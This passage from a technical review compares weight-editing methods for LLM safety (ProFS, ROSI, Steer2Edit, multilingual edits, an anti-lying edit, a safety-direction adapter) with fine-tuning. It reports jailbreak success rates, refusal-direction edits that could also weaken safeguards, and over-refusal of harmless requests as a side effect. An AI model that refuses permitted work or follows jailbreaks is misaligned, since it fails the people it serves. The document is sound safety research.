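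Σ (aᵢxᵢ⁺ᵀ − bᵢxᵢ⁻ᵀ),

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the vectors for the toxic and harmless texts, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the output vectors of the words that follow them. Like ProFS, DPO contrasts the vectors for paired texts. But it adds the contrasts up and relies on a large sample for the noise to cancel, while singular value decomposition picks out the strongest directions directly. This is a plausible reason why ProFS needs fewer pairs.

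However, the derivation alone doesn't show that the two changes are alike. The text vectors in the formula are rows, which determine the inputs that W responds to, whereas ProFS restricts the columns, which determine W's outputs.

Uppaal and colleagues partly filled this gap by projecting the first DPO gradient for GPT-2's MLP matrices onto the toxic subspace, the output directions that ProFS removes. The projection was much larger than for a random matrix, and it increased in later layers and with more preference pairs. But it was always less than half as long as the whole gradient, so more than three quarters of the gradient's squared length lay outside the toxic subspace. The measurement also covers only the first gradient, while a complete DPO run takes many steps. The argument helps to explain ProFS's results but doesn't guarantee that ProFS and DPO produce similar models.

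### Stronger refusals and their side effects

ROSI and Steer2Edit are meant to make models refuse harmful requests more often. Abu Shairah and colleagues estimate ROSI's direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun and colleagues edit individual attention heads and MLP units, strengthening those whose average output points towards refusal and weakening those that point away from it. They test with jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get around a model's safety training.

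| Edit | Model | Safety (%): before | After | Side effect (%): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSI | Llama 3.2 (1B) | 79.5 | 92.7 | 99.2 | 95.9 |
| ROSI | Yi (6B) | 81.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| ROSI | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 90.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.4 |
| Steer2Edit | Llama 2 (7B) | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Steer2Edit | Llama 2 (70B) | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Steer2Edit | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |

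For ROSI, the safety column shows the share of plain harmful requests refused, and the side-effect column shows the share of harmless requests answered. For Steer2Edit, the same columns show the share of jailbreaks refused and the average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. Steer2Edit's effect on accuracy varied greatly between models. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 lost almost a third, while Qwen2.5-VL lost almost none.

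A model that refuses plainly harmful requests may still comply with disguised ones. ROSI raised the refusal rate of an "uncensored" Llama 3.1, which its developers had trained to ignore safety, from 65.8% to 100%. Yet jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection still succeeded 82.8% of the time, down from 94.0%. ROSI did much better on the ordinary 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, where the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

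A model can also score well on safety by refusing too much, so comparisons between methods are much more informative when their rates of wrongful refusal are similar. Llama 2 wrongly refused 60.1% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests before Steer2Edit and 66.4% afterwards. With the edit, it refused 88.1% of jailbreaks. When Sun and colleagues instead used a steering vector, at a strength that led to 65.8% wrongful refusals, the model refused only 60.5% of jailbreaks.

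Sun and colleagues also tried to add refusals with AlphaEdit, preserving the keys of harmless prompts. Llama 2's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts rose from 49.9% to 50.3%. They conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for adding refusals, but they applied AlphaEdit to a single MLP layer and Steer2Edit to components throughout the model. The number of layers edited could explain the difference in results just as well.

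### Safety in other languages

Models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) compares an edit for this problem with MPO, which trains a model's safety in other languages to resemble its safety in English. The edit selects MLP units that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, then changes their weights so that a translated harmful request activates them as the English original does.

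The table combines their results for eight languages, with 313 harmful requests in each.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Original | Edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2 (1.5B) | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
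| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Overall, the edit reduced unsafe answers more than MPO training did on the two Llama models, but less on all five Qwen models. Some differences were very large. In Bengali, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 gave 187 unsafe answers originally, 150 after the edit and 21 after MPO. In Hebrew, the edit made both Llama models slightly less safe. Combining the methods gave the lowest overall rate of unsafe answers on every model, so a developer who has the resources for training has little reason to use only one.

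Neither method was consistently better at preserving other abilities. On multilingual mathematics problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy went from 32.0% to 31.6% with the edit and to 38.4% with MPO. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 25.1% with the edit and to 23.1% with MPO.

### Resisting instructions to lie

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, rescale individual weights instead of adding or removing a direction. In the simplest version, they ask a model 25 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer falsely and once truthfully. They look for input coordinates that are much more active when the model is told to answer falsely. In each matrix, they then select the 4% of weights that combine a large size with a large difference in activity, and shrink, delete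 or reverse them.

In tests on five models with three to eight billion weights, models ordered to lie answered honestly 63.0% of the time before the edit and 84.9% after it on one benchmark, and 54.5% and 79.4% on another. A system prompt demanding honesty produced honesty rates of 77.4% and 53.8% on the two benchmarks. A separate edit, tested on a similar set of models, reduced the rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%, and to 11.9% when combined with a prompt demanding fairness.

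The honesty edit also made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction. In multi-turn conversations, two of four models lied more often after the edit. The edit against sexism lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of the comparison because it needs gradients and labelled replies, which they regard as a different class of requirement. I don't find this convincing for such a small dataset, since someone could write honest answers to 25 general-knowledge questions in a few minutes.

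### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless instructions with LoRA, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%. When they applied ROSI before the same fine-tuning, the model still refused 98.6% of harmful requests.

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model can't make an edit that has to come before fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead take a safety direction from the original aligned model and add it to its fine-tuned descendants as a removable rank-one patch. They tested models that other people had published, using 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks.

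Eight models related to the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the aligned original, and the patch raised their scores by about 8.5 points. One of the eight, the base model from before instruction training, was 17.5 points behind. Without it, the average gap was only 3.1 points, so only part of the gain is well described as repair. These models had also lost 9.5 points of general ability, and the patch hardly changed that.

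Relatives of a small Qwen3 model were, on average, no less safe than the original. Their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests. The patch still raised their safety scores above the original's, but with a sharper trade-off against wrongful refusals and general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it.

Fine-tuning can make this kind of repair with very little data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restored the safety of fine-tuned models by gradient training on a single safety example, which weakens the case that only edits can work with so little data. ROSI can also work with a single pair of instructions, which raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 from 89.8% to 99.1%, so neither approach necessarily needs much data. DPO needed many pairs in the toxicity tests, but that result applies to DPO on that task, not to gradient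 training in general.

A gradient step on a single example can also make a simple weight change. Each token adds only a rank-one term to a matrix's gradient, so a plain gradient step on a 100-token example makes a change of rank at most 100, even if the matrix has thousands of rows and columns.

### What the theorems cover

The proofs in these studies concern internal quantities or the solution to a chosen optimisation problem, and none covers the behaviour that the researchers tested.

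| Edit | What the mathematics establishes | What the researchers chose by testing |
|---|---|---|
| ProFS | The matrix writes nothing along the estimated directions | The number of directions |
| ROSI | The edit changes the output only along one direction | The layer that supplies the direction |
| Steer2Edit | The form and strength of each edit are optimal for stated objectives | Three settings that control strength and sparsity |
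| Liang and colleagues | The update is the best low-rank solution to a least-squares problem | The threshold for selecting units |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | A bound on how much one layer's output changes | The prompts and the edit strength |
| Han and Takahashi | Their stated contributions include no theorem | They compared six ways of finding the direction |

In Steer2Edit, for example, each component gets a score g between −1 and 1 for how well its average output agrees with the desired direction. The strength of its edit is

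λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with a score of 0.5 gets a strength of 1.5, and one with a score of 0.1 gets no edit. Sun and colleagues prove that this rule maximises total agreement minus a penalty on the strengths. The theorem doesn't show that maximising this quantity produces refusals, or which ρ and α to use. The researchers first tried 125 combinations of settings, discarded those that made the model write nonsense, and then searched more finely around the best ones. The search took only minutes per model, but the final edit depended on many rounds of testing.

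Liang and colleagues solve a simplified version of their problem. They want a non-linear function to output certain activations, but their least-squares objective fits the function's inputs to those values. If the target is 2 and the function is SiLU, which Llama models use, a perfect solution to the simplified problem produces an output of about 1.76.

For the honesty edit, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show that if they edit only weights with positive scores, their upper bound on the change is at most 37% as large for truthful prompts as for lying ones. Because these are only upper bounds, the actual change could still be larger for truthful prompts than for lying ones.

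The same kind of edit can also weaken safeguards, so proving that an edit made the specified change does not prove that the change is beneficial.

### The missing control

A fair comparison would give the edit and fine-tuning the same examples, try several strengths of each, and compare models with equal weight changes or equal side effects. Abu Shairah and colleagues write that ROSI achieves robustness comparable to fine-tuning with far fewer resources, but they tested fine-tuning only as a step before or after ROSI, not as an alternative way to add refusals.

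Sun and colleagues come closest to running the missing control. They fine-tuned models on examples from the dataset that had supplied Steer2Edit's directions. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often made the models, especially Mistral, refuse harmless requests too. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on small datasets shifts a model's behaviour too broadly.

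But the two methods used different examples. Steer2Edit used the difference between refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones, while fine-tuning used only the refusals. Training only on refusals does nothing to reinforce answering harmless questions, so including the helpful answers might have prevented much of the damage.

Rank-one LoRA is a better match for Steer2Edit in rank, because all of Steer2Edit's changes within a matrix write along the same direction and so together have rank one. But the two updates can still differ in size, and the LoRA update may have been too small to matter.

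A stricter experiment would fix the output direction r and use gradient descent to learn only the row w in the update r wᵀ, on the same examples as the edit. Both updates would then change the matrix's output only along r, so any difference in safety would come from how each method chose w.
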